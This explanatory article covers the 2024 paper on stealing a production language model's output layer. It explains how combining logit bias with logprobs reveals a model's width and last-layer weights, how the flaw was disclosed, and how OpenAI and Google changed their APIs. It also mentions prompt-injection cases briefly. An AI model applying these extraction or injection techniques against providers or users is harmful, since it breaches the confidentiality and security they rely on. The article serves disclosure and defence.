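# Responsible disclosure and API changes after "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model"

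## What the flaw was and which API features exposed it

Companies that sell access to language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, usually keep the models on their own servers. Customers send prompts and receive outputs through an API, an interface that other software can call. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a computer security paper published in March 2024 by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, describes a way to recover a model's last layer through that interface alone. Security researchers call this model stealing, which means learning a model's parameters, or copying its behaviour, by querying it. The team told the affected providers privately before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

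Carlini and colleagues came from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington, OpenAI and McGill University. The paper's conference record lists thirteen authors, and a July 2024 revision adds a fourteenth, Itay Yona of Google DeepMind.

The attack mattered because providers had stopped publishing even basic facts about their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Google's PaLM 2 report also leaves out size and architecture, according to the passage that Carlini and colleagues quote. They explain OpenAI's two reasons by noting that these models are expensive to train and that a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. The attack reveals a model's width, which often correlates with its total parameter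 count, so it uncovers part of what the companies had decided to hide.

### Tokens, logits and logprobs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which in English range from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a guide for developers, gives the example "ChatGPT is great!", which splits into six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use, and GPT-4's has about 100,000.

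To choose the next token, the model first computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns them into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that everything is positive and adds up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i. The token's logprob, y_i, is the natural logarithm of its probability. Taking the logarithm of the formula gives y_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j), so a logprob is the logit minus a normalising term that is the same for every token.

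A logprob of 0 means certainty, and the more negative the number, the less likely the token. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. "Art" gets a logprob of −0.028, or 97 per cent, and "Sports" gets −4.28, or 1.4 per cent. Customers use logprobs to judge how confident the model is in a classification, or to decide whether to show an autocomplete suggestion. At the time, the API returned logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens at each position.

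Logit bias, a separate setting, lets the customer add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax runs. According to OpenAI's help page, the number can range from −100 to 100. One example on the page discourages the word "pot" in a sentence about making soup, so that the model might write "saucepan" instead.

### Why the outputs reveal the width

The flaw lies in how a model computes its logits. The earlier layers turn the prompt into an internal state, a list of h numbers, where h is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The last layer, the output layer (Carlini and colleagues call it the embedding projection layer), is a matrix with one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies that token's row by the internal state, entry by entry, and adds up the products. In matrix notation, z = W·g, where z is the list of logits,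 W the output layer and g the internal state.

The internal state is much shorter than the list of logits. The openly released LLaMA models, for instance, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but an internal state of only 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. A toy model with four tokens and an internal state of two numbers illustrates the consequence.

| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit for state (2, 1) | Logit for state (1, 3) | Logit for state (3, 4) |
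| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (1, −1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The logits (3, 4, 7, −1) are the sum of (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2), because the state (3, 4) is the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3) and the output layer only multiplies and adds. Every possible state is a weighted sum of (2, 1) and (1, 3), so every output of this model is a sum of those two lists of logits with the same weights. C's logit always equals A's plus B's, and D's always equals A's minus B's, so the model can never output (3, 4, 7, 0).

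Suppose someone sees only the logits, not the rows or the states. Two of the lists of logits are independent, and any further list is a combination of those two, so the width must be two.

The same counting works on a real model with more prompts. After somewhat more than h prompts, each new list of logits is a combination of earlier ones, apart from small rounding errors. All these lists are points in a space with one dimension per token, but they lie close to a subspace with only h dimensions. To find h despite the rounding errors, Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how far a set of vectors spreads in each independent direction, and looked for the point where the spread drops sharply. They tried this on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them the count was right to within one. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave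 757 instead of the published 768. The team traced the gap to the model itself, whose internal states spread in only 757 directions at its default precision.

Softmax does not hide the pattern. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported the same leak at about the same time and proved that a model's probabilities obey the same restriction as its logits. The toy model illustrates why. With the state (2, 1), the logprobs of A, B, C and D are about −1.49, −2.49, −0.49 and −2.49. Each is the logit minus 3.49, so the differences between the tokens' logprobs are the same as the differences between their logits.

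Yang, Dai and colleagues had already described the restriction in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), but they treated it as a problem of quality, because a model that is too narrow cannot express every pattern of next-word probabilities that a natural language may need. The 2024 papers showed that commercial APIs let customers see enough of the output to measure the bottleneck from outside.

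### How logit bias and logprobs combine

An API that returns only five logprobs per position seems safe against this counting method. The method needs scores for the same set of more than h tokens across many prompts, but the API returns only the five most likely tokens, which can change with each prompt.

Logit bias removes that obstacle, because a large enough bias lifts an unlikely token into the visible list. The bias also changes the normalising term, which shifts every logprob in the reply by the same amount. Subtracting one logprob from another in the same reply cancels the term.

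Take R to be a token that is visible anyway, i the token that the customer lifts, and B the bias. If N is the normalising term after the bias, the reply contains y_R = z_R − N and y_i = z_i + B − N. Subtracting and rearranging gives

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

so the customer learns the true gap between the two original logits. That is all anyone could hope to learn from probabilities, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. It is also enough for the attack.

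Suppose the toy model's API shows only the two most likely tokens. For the state (2, 1) these are C and A, so D is hidden. Adding a bias of 10 to D raises its logit from 1 to 11, and the API now returns log probabilities of −0.0005 for D and −8.0005 for C. The formula gives −8.0005 + 0.0005 + 10 = 2, which is the gap between C's logit of 3 and D's original logit of 1. Carlini and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign before the bias B, which would give −18 here. This looks like a typesetting error, since their extraction worked and the equivalent equation in Finlayson and colleagues has the correct sign.

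Each feature is far less revealing without the other. Logprobs alone cover only the tokens the model ranks highest. With logit bias alone, a customer can see which token ranks first but not its probability. Slower attacks still work in that case, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that the attack is about ten times cheaper when both features are available. Whether a provider was exposed depended on logit bias. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), providers such as Anthropic that had never offered the setting were not vulnerable to this attack.

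### What the team extracted

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five models that were available on 1 January 2024. The table gives the results they reported.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries for the size | Cost of the size | Cost of the whole output layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
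| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. Earlier attempts to guess the sizes of OpenAI's models had instead compared their benchmark scores with those of models of known size.

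Finding the size costs less than copying the layer because it requires scores for only slightly more than h tokens, while copying the layer requires scores for the entire vocabulary. The fourfold cost difference between the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions is probably due in large part to formatting, since customers pay by the token and the team counted seven extra tokens of overhead on each gpt-3.5-turbo query.

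The team copied the whole layer only for ada and babbage. It writes in one sentence of the paper that the full attack worked on all five models, but in the notes to its results it says that it did not carry out the attack on the other three, to protect the weights. The recovered weights differed from the real ones by a root-mean-square error of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the tests on open models. The team measured these errors after aligning its matrix with the real one, which an outsider could not do without the real weights.

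### What stayed out of reach

The toy model shows why that alignment matters. Doubling every number in its output layer and halving every internal state leaves the logits unchanged. So does any reversible mixing of the matrix's two columns, if the internal states are adjusted to undo it. An outsider therefore recovers W·G, the output layer W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix G. For ada, G has about a million entries. The relations between tokens survive (C's row is still the sum of A's and B's), but the outsider does not know the coordinates the rest of the model uses.

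Nearly all current models rescale the internal state to a fixed length just before the output layer, which places the states on a sphere and the logits on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid. An attacker who fits that ellipsoid can, in principle, narrow the unknown transformation down to a rotation. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) estimated that collecting enough outputs would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The computation needed for the fit grows with the sixth power of the model's width. By their rough extrapolation, the fit for a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used. The rotation itself cannot be recovered from the outputs, because Carlini and colleagues proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can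 absorb a rotation into its other layers without changing any output.

The attack also reaches only the model's last layer. It works because the logits are a linear function of the internal state, and the earlier layers are not linear. Older methods for copying small neural networks exactly can handle some non-linear layers, but they require feeding in arbitrary real numbers and measuring tiny changes in the output, while a language model accepts only tokens. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

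By June 2026, no one had found a way to extend the attack to layers below the output layer. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argued that a better technique would not solve the problem. In a small simulated network, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix below the output layer without affecting the outputs, so no number of queries could determine those weights. This is a good argument that an attacker can't recover the exact parameters, but a weaker argument that an attacker can't copy the model, because a working copy doesn't need to match weights that never affect the output.

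*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proved that an attacker can exactly recover the parameters of a simplified version of attention, the transformer component that weighs earlier tokens against each other, using a number of queries that grows with the square of the width. The proof assumes a much easier setting, in which the attacker can submit any vectors and read the component's output directly, which no commercial API allows. The guarantee also fails when several attention units run side by side, as in real models, because different parameters can then produce identical behaviour.

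Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer. They were more concerned that their attack had recovered any exact parameters from a production model, and that later attacks might recover more.

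## Disclosing the flaw before publication

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product usually tell its maker privately and agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix, a practice called responsible disclosure. Carlini and colleagues allowed 90 days, which they describe as standard. Most of the dates below come from their blog post.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | The team finds the method but sees no interesting use for it |
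| October 2023 | The team realises that the method would work on commercial APIs |
| November 2023 | The team builds a proof of concept |
| December 2023 | The team notifies providers privately |
| 1–19 February 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues, working separately, query gpt-3.5-turbo |
| Shortly before 3 March 2024 | Google changes its API |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI changes its API |
| 11 March 2024 | The team publishes its paper |
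| 14 March 2024 | Finlayson and colleagues publish theirs |
| July 2024 | A revision of the first paper adds Itay Yona as an author |

Ninety days after 1 December 2023 was 29 February 2024. If the team counted the 90 days strictly, it sent its notices in the first four days of December, and Google acted at most a few days before OpenAI.

### From a known method to a private notice

For three years the team had nothing to disclose, because it knew of no product that the method affected. In October 2023, the researchers saw that APIs like the one behind ChatGPT exposed enough information for the method to work. They built a working attack before writing to anyone, which took until November but let them offer providers a demonstration as well as a theory.

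Carlini and colleagues then notified every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also notified several popular services unaffected by the attack, because a variant might work there. According to the July 2024 revision, they sent advance copies of the paper to all potentially affected parties, including some for which they could not precisely verify the attack. The drawback was that, for three months, companies with no flaw of their own to fix knew how to measure a competitor's model. Without the notice, those companies would have learned of the technique when it became public.

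### Permission, confirmation and deletion

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything from its models, since a successful test would reveal numbers that the company kept secret. They write that they chose the five OpenAI models in the paper because they had no advance permission to test other production models. They also name Google's PaLM-2 as vulnerable but report no measurement of it, so the evidence for that claim is limited to the features of PaLM-2's API and Google's decision to change them.

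Nobody outside a company can check a guess about its secret model, so OpenAI's cooperation solved a scientific problem as well as an ethical one.

The team published the sizes of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because it judged that the numbers could do no harm now that OpenAI had deprecated those models. It withheld the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models at OpenAI's request and did not copy the full layers of the three newer models. It also released code that tests some of the attacks without querying an API directly.

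Carlini and colleagues state that they deleted all data associated with the attack. In a footnote, they say they had already deleted the GPT-3.5 logprobs, "due to security constraints", when they thought of a further test. The test shows whether a model rescales its internal state with LayerNorm or RMSNorm, two common methods. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the state's numbers, which removes one independent direction. The model then adds a constant that normally hides the missing direction. Subtracting the average list of logits from every list cancels this constant, so the count of directions falls by one if the model uses LayerNorm. The team still had its data for ada and babbage and found that both use LayerNorm, but it could not test GPT-3.5 because it had deleted the logprobs.

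### Insiders and outsiders

Eight of the thirteen original authors worked at Google DeepMind, and one, Eric Wallace, worked at OpenAI. These connections probably helped the team reach people who could authorise an attack on live models and confirm secret numbers, although the team does not describe how it obtained permission. Having colleagues at a company did not guarantee a published test, since the PaLM-2 result is missing.

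The work of Finlayson and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, suggests how useful the access was. Their paper mentions neither permission from OpenAI nor advance notice to it, and they had nobody to confirm their result. They found that OpenAI's API returned different numbers when they repeated the same query, as if their queries were going to several slightly different copies of the model. To tell the copies apart, they left two likely tokens unbiased in each query and used the gap between those tokens' logprobs as a fingerprint. They estimated that this raised the number of calls needed for a full list of scores from 25,000 to about 133,000. They noted that Carlini's team seemed not to have met this problem, "perhaps because they had access to a more stable API endpoint than ours".

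Other outsiders have had mixed results. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes how a researcher told OpenAI, through the reporting platform Bugcrowd, that an attacker could make ChatGPT leak users' personal information. The report came back as "non applicable". MITRE, an American non-profit that assigns reference numbers to software flaws, declined to assign one because ChatGPT is a web application that customers do not control. IPA, a Japanese agency, said that OpenAI's terms of use prevented it from acting. The researcher then published as soon as possible, arguing that the flaw was severe and that OpenAI could easily fix it by temporarily stopping ChatGPT from opening web addresses supplied by users.

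Google handled a later report differently. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025) showed that attackers could exploit AI assistants through instructions hidden in emails and calendar invitations. Google asked the researchers for 90 days, met them by video and, by its own account, deployed several defences before they published.

Two cases can't separate the effect of who reports a flaw from the effect of what the flaw is, but the kind of flaw clearly matters. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 96 of them, or 36 per cent, had no channel for reports. Only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among policies that covered model extraction, 90 per cent accepted reports of it, compared with 71 per cent for prompt injection (hidden instructions, as used in the two cases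 above) and 27 per cent for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. An outsider who found a way to steal part of a model would thus have a fair chance of having the report considered by a company with a policy, but that doesn't mean the company would permit testing the attack on a live model.

### The authorship record and Itay Yona's part

The version that Carlini and colleagues posted on 11 March 2024 has the same thirteen authors as the conference proceedings, so Yona's name first appears in the July revision.

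That revision also extends the appendix on the ellipsoid fit, which narrows the unknown matrix in the recovered layer to an orthogonal one (a rotation or reflection). In March, Carlini and colleagues only outlined the fit, said they had not applied it to the models in the paper, and left improving it as an open problem. Their equations centred the ellipsoid at the origin.

By July the outline had become an eight-step procedure that also works when the ellipsoid is off-centre. It subtracts one output from all the others, so that the ellipsoid passes through the origin, and then solves for its shape and centre together. Carlini and colleagues report that the procedure worked on Pythia-14M, a very small open model. It needs h(h+1)/2 + h + 1 outputs, where h is the model's width, or 525,825 for ada, whose width is 1,024.

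The revision that added Yona as an author and introduced the new procedure also made other changes, including a new statement on the ethics of publishing. The paper does not list who contributed what, and nothing in the record credits Yona with the procedure, the statement or the disclosure, which was over by the time Yona's name appeared. The ACL Anthology's page for Itay Yona lists later co-written work on memorised training data and on a new way of jailbreaking models. Yona does not seem to have commented publicly on how researchers should disclose flaws.

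### Related discoveries during the 90 days

Parts of the attack were public before the team sent its first notice. Yang, Dai and colleagues had described the restriction on a model's outputs in 2017. In November 2023, Morris, Zhao and colleagues published *Language Model Inversion*, which shows how to adjust logit bias to recover the probabilities that an API hides.

Two more works appeared during the 90 days. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that both use a procedure similar to one of theirs for the first half of the attack, recovering hidden scores (logits). Chiu's program openlogprobs applies a small bias across the vocabulary and keeps raising it for the tokens that have not yet appeared. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase and colleagues choose each token's bias to cancel an estimate of its logit.

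The second of these is poor evidence of independent discovery, because four of its five authors, Hayase, Carlini, Tramèr and Nasr, also belonged to the team that was keeping the attack secret. Its publication shows how hard it is to keep a technique secret when parts of it are useful for other research.

Finlayson and colleagues are the stronger case. They had the whole attack, ran it in February 2024 while OpenAI's API was still open to it, and published three days after Carlini's team. They measured gpt-3.5-turbo's width at between 4,600 and 4,650, using nearly 6,000 outputs. They thought this was too high, because corrupted outputs can only raise the measurement, and settled on 4,096, a power of two and a common width for language models. For a true width of 4,096 to look like 4,600, about 504 of the outputs, or more than 8 per cent, would have to be corrupt. They also considered 4,608,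 the sum of two powers of two, which falls inside the measured range without assuming any corrupt outputs. Their preference for 4,096 is reasonable, but it relies as much on a guess about OpenAI's habits as on the measurement.

They tested version 0125 of gpt-3.5-turbo, whereas the widths that OpenAI had asked Carlini's team to withhold belong to version 1106 and the instruct model. OpenAI may have changed the width between versions. Still, their result gave readers a rough idea of the withheld widths, so the secrecy that OpenAI requested achieved very little.

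### Would others have found it anyway?

The July revision contains an Impact Statement that the March version lacks. In it, Carlini and colleagues argue that the vulnerability "exists whether or not we report on it" and that malicious actors would probably discover it too, especially since it is simple to identify. They cite Finlayson's work as evidence and add that documenting the vulnerability early helps keep future systems secure.

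By early 2024 a second group, Finlayson's, had found the flaw without inside help, using ideas that were already public. But the flaw looks simple mostly in hindsight. Carlini's team included specialists in model stealing, and they still took three years to see that their method applied to commercial APIs. Finlayson's group were also academics who study language models closely, so their success is weaker evidence that a criminal or a competitor would have found the flaw.

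The authors also had a professional interest in publishing. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to TWIML's podcast interview *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. This interest is a reason to test their argument against the case for silence, though it does not make the argument wrong.

That case is strongest where the paper helps an attacker get around the fix. After OpenAI restricted its API, Carlini and colleagues developed and published slower attacks that need no logprobs. They also suggested that a stolen output layer might help someone design stronger jailbreaks. But Morris, Zhao and colleagues had already published a basic version of the slower attack, and a provider cannot judge a fix without knowing which attacks still work. The harm at stake was also small, since the team saw no immediate practical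 use for the stolen layer.

Private notices could not reach companies that had not yet built an API. A new provider might have offered the same two settings together without suspecting a problem. Warning such companies seems a better reason for publishing than the likelihood of rediscovery, because it holds even if no attacker would have found the flaw.

If others are likely to rediscover a flaw, that also counts against waiting. Anyone who found this one in January or February 2024 could use it while customers and smaller providers knew nothing. Some maintainers of open-source software now reject waiting periods for this reason. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a thread on a security mailing list, Stanley (2026) described a flood of reports from researchers who search code with language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could trivially find any flaw discovered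 this way, and to stop working on such flaws in secret. Willy went further in the same thread and said that secrecy now works against security, because users stay exposed for as long as maintainers hold back a fix. Willy therefore releases fixes promptly and leaves unneeded details out of their notes.

Their reasoning applies only partly to hosted models. Open-source maintainers publish their code, so a fix can itself reveal the flaw, and users remain exposed until they install it. OpenAI and Google could change their APIs for all customers at once, so a waiting period needs to last only as long as it takes them to choose and deploy a fix.

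### A standard way to report flaws

Carlini's team had to work out which companies to tell and contact them itself. Researchers at large companies still work this way. Google Cloud says its staff found flaws in Vertex AI, its platform for building AI systems, then discovered similar ones at another large cloud provider and reported them through that provider's usual process. For outsiders, Google has set up a dedicated reward programme for AI flaws. Google said in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that its reward programmes had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related reports. Such a programme gives researchers a clear way to report flaws to one company, but it does not alert the others.

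In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to close that gap. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both. A researcher who wants every affected company to know must therefore fill in a different form for each. The forms range from 7 fields to 53, and few ask whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to set priorities.

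FLARE-AI, the system they built after consulting 49 experts, replaces these forms with a single form that has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It produces a standard report that software can read. The researcher can download the report or send it to chosen developers, government agencies and flaw databases. When a report names a model, the software adds the relevant developer to the recipients. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design.

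A system like this would have suited a flaw that several providers shared. But each additional recipient is another place from which an unfixed flaw can leak, a risk that Carlini's team faced on a smaller scale. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such information could attract attackers, and they designed FLARE-AI to keep no central store of reports. They have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. Researchers must also still negotiate permission to attack a live model and confirmation of the result, both of which OpenAI gave Carlini's team.

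## Choosing a fix, and what OpenAI and Google changed

Logit bias and logprobs both had legitimate uses, so a provider could not stop the leak without taking something away from customers or paying for a redesign. Carlini and colleagues described eight options.

| Option | Effect on the attack | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove logit bias | Stops it | Customers lose token-by-token control of the output |
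| Replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens | Stops it, if the list is short | Customers can ban tokens but not nudge them |
| Redesign the output layer | Stops it | The provider needs a new model, perhaps with a far larger last layer |
| Fake a larger width | Hides the true width | The outputs contain a little noise |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in one query | Makes it about ten times more expensive | Customers who need both together lose out |
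| Add noise to the logits | Makes the stolen copy less accurate | The outputs become less useful |
| Limit logit-bias queries per prompt | Stops an attacker collecting enough scores | The provider must track and pool customers' queries |
| Detect suspicious use | Catches careless attackers | Attackers can often evade existing detectors |

### How the options work

Removing logit bias is the surest of these fixes. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full list of scores from an API without logit bias. Carlini's team warned that other settings might leak logits too, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, if it is left unrestricted. But removing logit bias also takes away a tool that researchers had used to keep a model's writing within set constraints and to imitate fine-tuning (further training) on models they could not retrain.

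A list of forbidden tokens would keep some of those uses. Carlini and colleagues write that it would still prevent the attack, but that depends on whether the API computes logprobs before or after applying the ban, which they do not discuss. If it computes them afterward, a customer who bans the visible tokens sees the next most likely ones, so the list would have to be much shorter than the model's width. OpenAI's existing limit of 300 biased tokens per query would be low enough for a model thousands of numbers wide.

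The leak exists because the output layer turns a short internal state directly into a much longer list of logits. Two proposed fixes would each require the provider to train a new model. Carlini and colleagues suggest splitting the output layer in two, with a non-linear step between the halves and a middle list longer than the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second half alone would have more than 10 billion weights, compared with about 410 million in an ordinary output layer for a model whose internal state has 4,096 numbers. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs that read and write bytes. There are only 256 possible bytes, so the output can be shorter than the internal state, leaving no bottleneck to measure.

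A provider can fake the width of a finished model by adding extra columns to the output layer, at right angles to the real ones, and feeding them random numbers. The extra columns have to be large enough to look real but too small to change the model's predictions noticeably. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making its width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. The method hides only the width, because the directions of the real layer are still among those the attacker recovers. An attacker who suspects the trick also still learns an upper limit on the true width.

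Adding noise to the logits makes the attack's measurements less accurate. The team simulated noise that stays the same when a customer repeats a prompt, so that averaging repeated answers would not remove it, and measured the error in the layers recovered from GPT-2, ada and babbage. The team did not measure how much worse the outputs became for customers, so the experiment doesn't establish how much noise a provider could acceptably add.

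Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did not hinder the attack when Carlini and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 7B. It would have been a convenient source of noise, since many operators already quantize their models to save memory. But the attack recovered the same width with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They conclude that the rounding barely disturbs the logits. The result is also to be expected because the leak comes from the shape of the output layer, and rounding changes only the values of the weights.

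Limiting queries is difficult. If each query returns five scores, a model with a width of 4,096 would need a limit of about 800 logit-bias queries per prompt. The provider could not base the limit on the width without revealing the width. It would also have to pool records across accounts to catch an attacker who uses several, which puts customers' privacy at risk.

Restricting logprobs and logit bias does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues considered an API that shows one logprob instead of five and allows only two bias values, 0 and −1. Their attack still recovered the logits, but it needed one query per logit instead of a quarter of a query, and the precision was about 6 bits instead of 23.

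### What the companies did

According to Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI and Google both chose to limit customers' ability to use logprobs and logit bias in the same query.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from using the echo setting together with logprobs but left each available alone. Echo returned the customer's prompt along with the model's output, and combining it with logprobs gave a score for every token of the prompt.

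This time OpenAI still accepted the combination but changed how it worked. A developer in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, worked out what had changed on 3 March 2024. The bias still influenced which token the model wrote, but the API now returned logprobs computed from the original logits. In the toy model from the first section, with the state (2, 1), a bias of 10 on token D would still make the model write D. But the list of the two most likely tokens would show C and A with their original logprobs of −0.49 and −1.49, so D's score would stay hidden.

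Google's change is less clear, because the paper's general description of both companies' fixes doesn't specify whether Google refused queries that used both features or, like OpenAI, changed what they returned. Anthropic had nothing to change because it had never offered logit bias.

OpenAI seems not to have told developers about the change. Its *Changelog*, which lists API updates, has no entry between 9 February and 14 March 2024. An announcement before 11 March could have pointed attackers to the unpublished flaw, but that was no longer a reason to stay silent once the paper was out. Developers had to work out the explanation themselves. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one user reported that a technique described earlier in the thread had stopped working around 4 March. Another blamed the model-stealing paper, after first linking to the wrong one. A user in another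 thread, *Logit_bias not working as expected*, gave the same explanation.

The changelog also shows that OpenAI did not add logprobs to its main chat interface until 15 December 2023. If Carlini's team counted its 90-day disclosure period strictly, OpenAI had already received the private notice by then. In that case, OpenAI extended the vulnerable combination to its chat models after learning of the problem. It withdrew the combination 79 days later.

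### Developers who lost a working feature

Some customers had built software that relied on the behaviour OpenAI removed. One forum user used GPT-4 to answer multiple-choice questionnaires and wanted a score for each of the options A to E. Adding a bias of 100 to those five letters had always filled the list of five logprobs with them. A month later, the same code returned B with a logprob close to 0, followed by "The", "Option" and two variants of B with a space or a quotation mark in front. It no longer returned scores for A, C, D and E. The developer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had used the same technique and asked for a way around the change.

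OpenAI reduced the loss, intentionally or not, by raising the number of logprobs available per position from 5 to 20, a change users noticed in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* If all five letters appear among the 20, the developer can divide each letter's probability by the sum of the five and get the same scores as before, because an equal bias on all five letters never changed their relative probabilities. If a letter falls outside the top 20, its score is unavailable.

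Developers who only need the model to pick one of the five letters have lost less. They can still use logit bias, and since August 2024 they have also been able to use Structured Outputs, an OpenAI feature that makes replies follow a format the developer specifies. Neither method provides the missing scores. As a user pointed out in *Can We Detect When Logit Bias Affects Output?*, developers also can't check that a bias took effect by looking for a change in the logprobs, because logit bias no longer changes them.

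### What the fix bought

The security gain can be estimated for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Copying the output layer takes 4,096 full lists of logits, or about 410 million logits in total. Finding the width takes only about 17 million (roughly 4,096 tokens on 4,096 prompts). Before the change, the best attack by Carlini and colleagues needed a quarter of a query per logit. Their best attack without logprobs needs 3.7 queries per logit. The dollar figures below assume $5 per million queries, the price implied by Finlayson and colleagues' estimates.

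| Goal | Queries before | Queries after | Cost before | Cost after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the width | 4.2 million | 62 million | $21 | $310 |
| Copy the output layer | 102 million | 1.5 billion | $512 | $7,600 |

The fix made the attack about 15 times more expensive, somewhat more than Carlini and colleagues' round figure of "10 times". Finding the width after the fix still takes fewer queries than copying the layer took before it. The fix therefore gives a company that mainly wants to hide its model's width little protection against anyone with a few hundred dollars.

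Finlayson and colleagues estimate a larger increase in the cost of copying the layer, from $410 or $512 with logprobs, depending on the method, to $16,384 without them. Their increase is larger mainly because they assumed an older, slower attack, published by Morris, Zhao and colleagues in 2023. The $16,384 figure also looks too low for that attack. They count 800,000 calls for each full list of scores, which matches their formula only if its logarithm is base 10. Carlini and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the same method with a base-2 logarithm, which gives about 2.7 million calls per list and a total of about $54,000. The mistake makes little practical difference, since an attacker would use the faster method, which costs about $7,600.

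The change makes the attack slower as well as more expensive. At a steady 10,000 queries per minute, the attack would have taken a week before the change and would take about 105 days after it. That gives a provider far more time to notice, and the model might be replaced before the attacker finishes.

A better attack might weaken this protection, but Carlini and colleagues calculated that little improvement is possible. Without usable logprobs, a reply reveals only the top token, so an attacker needs at least about 3 queries per logit to match the precision of their best attack, which used 3.7. The calculation assumes that the logits are independent of one another. They admit this is unrealistic, and the leak itself contradicts it, since a real model's logits follow a pattern that an attacker can learn.

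Finlayson and colleagues consider the restriction insufficient because of that pattern. Every list of scores is a combination of 4,096 independent lists, so an attacker who has collected those needs only 4,096 scores from each new list and can calculate the other 96,000 or so. This reduces the number of scores the attacker must collect per list by a factor of about 24.

The arithmetic is right, but the saving starts only after the attacker has paid for the first 4,096 lists. Those lists are enough to recover the layer, so the shortcut saves nothing for someone who wants only the layer or its width. It helps people who want many complete outputs for another purpose, such as training an imitation of the model or reconstructing a hidden prompt. At the prices above, 10,000 lists would cost about $18,500 without the shortcut and about $8,000 with it.

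The objection is more serious if attackers share their results. Finlayson and colleagues point out that one person could pay the initial cost and publish the result for everyone else. Anyone who collected the lists before March 2024 did so at the old price and could keep them after the fix. But a shared copy is useful only until the provider retrains the output layer, so the risk is greatest for models that stay on sale unchanged for a long time.

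Raising the attack's price fifteenfold while keeping both features available separately was a reasonable compromise for a flaw with no known harmful use. The higher price would be a poor defence if someone found a valuable use for the stolen layer, because $7,600 is a small sum for a competitor.

### Access in late 2026

OpenAI still documents both features, but not for every model. Its chat interface reference, *Create chat completion*, includes logit bias and up to 20 logprobs per position. OpenAI warns there that support for settings varies, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A help page that OpenAI updated in December 2026 still explains how to use logit bias on "supported" chat models but doesn't list them.

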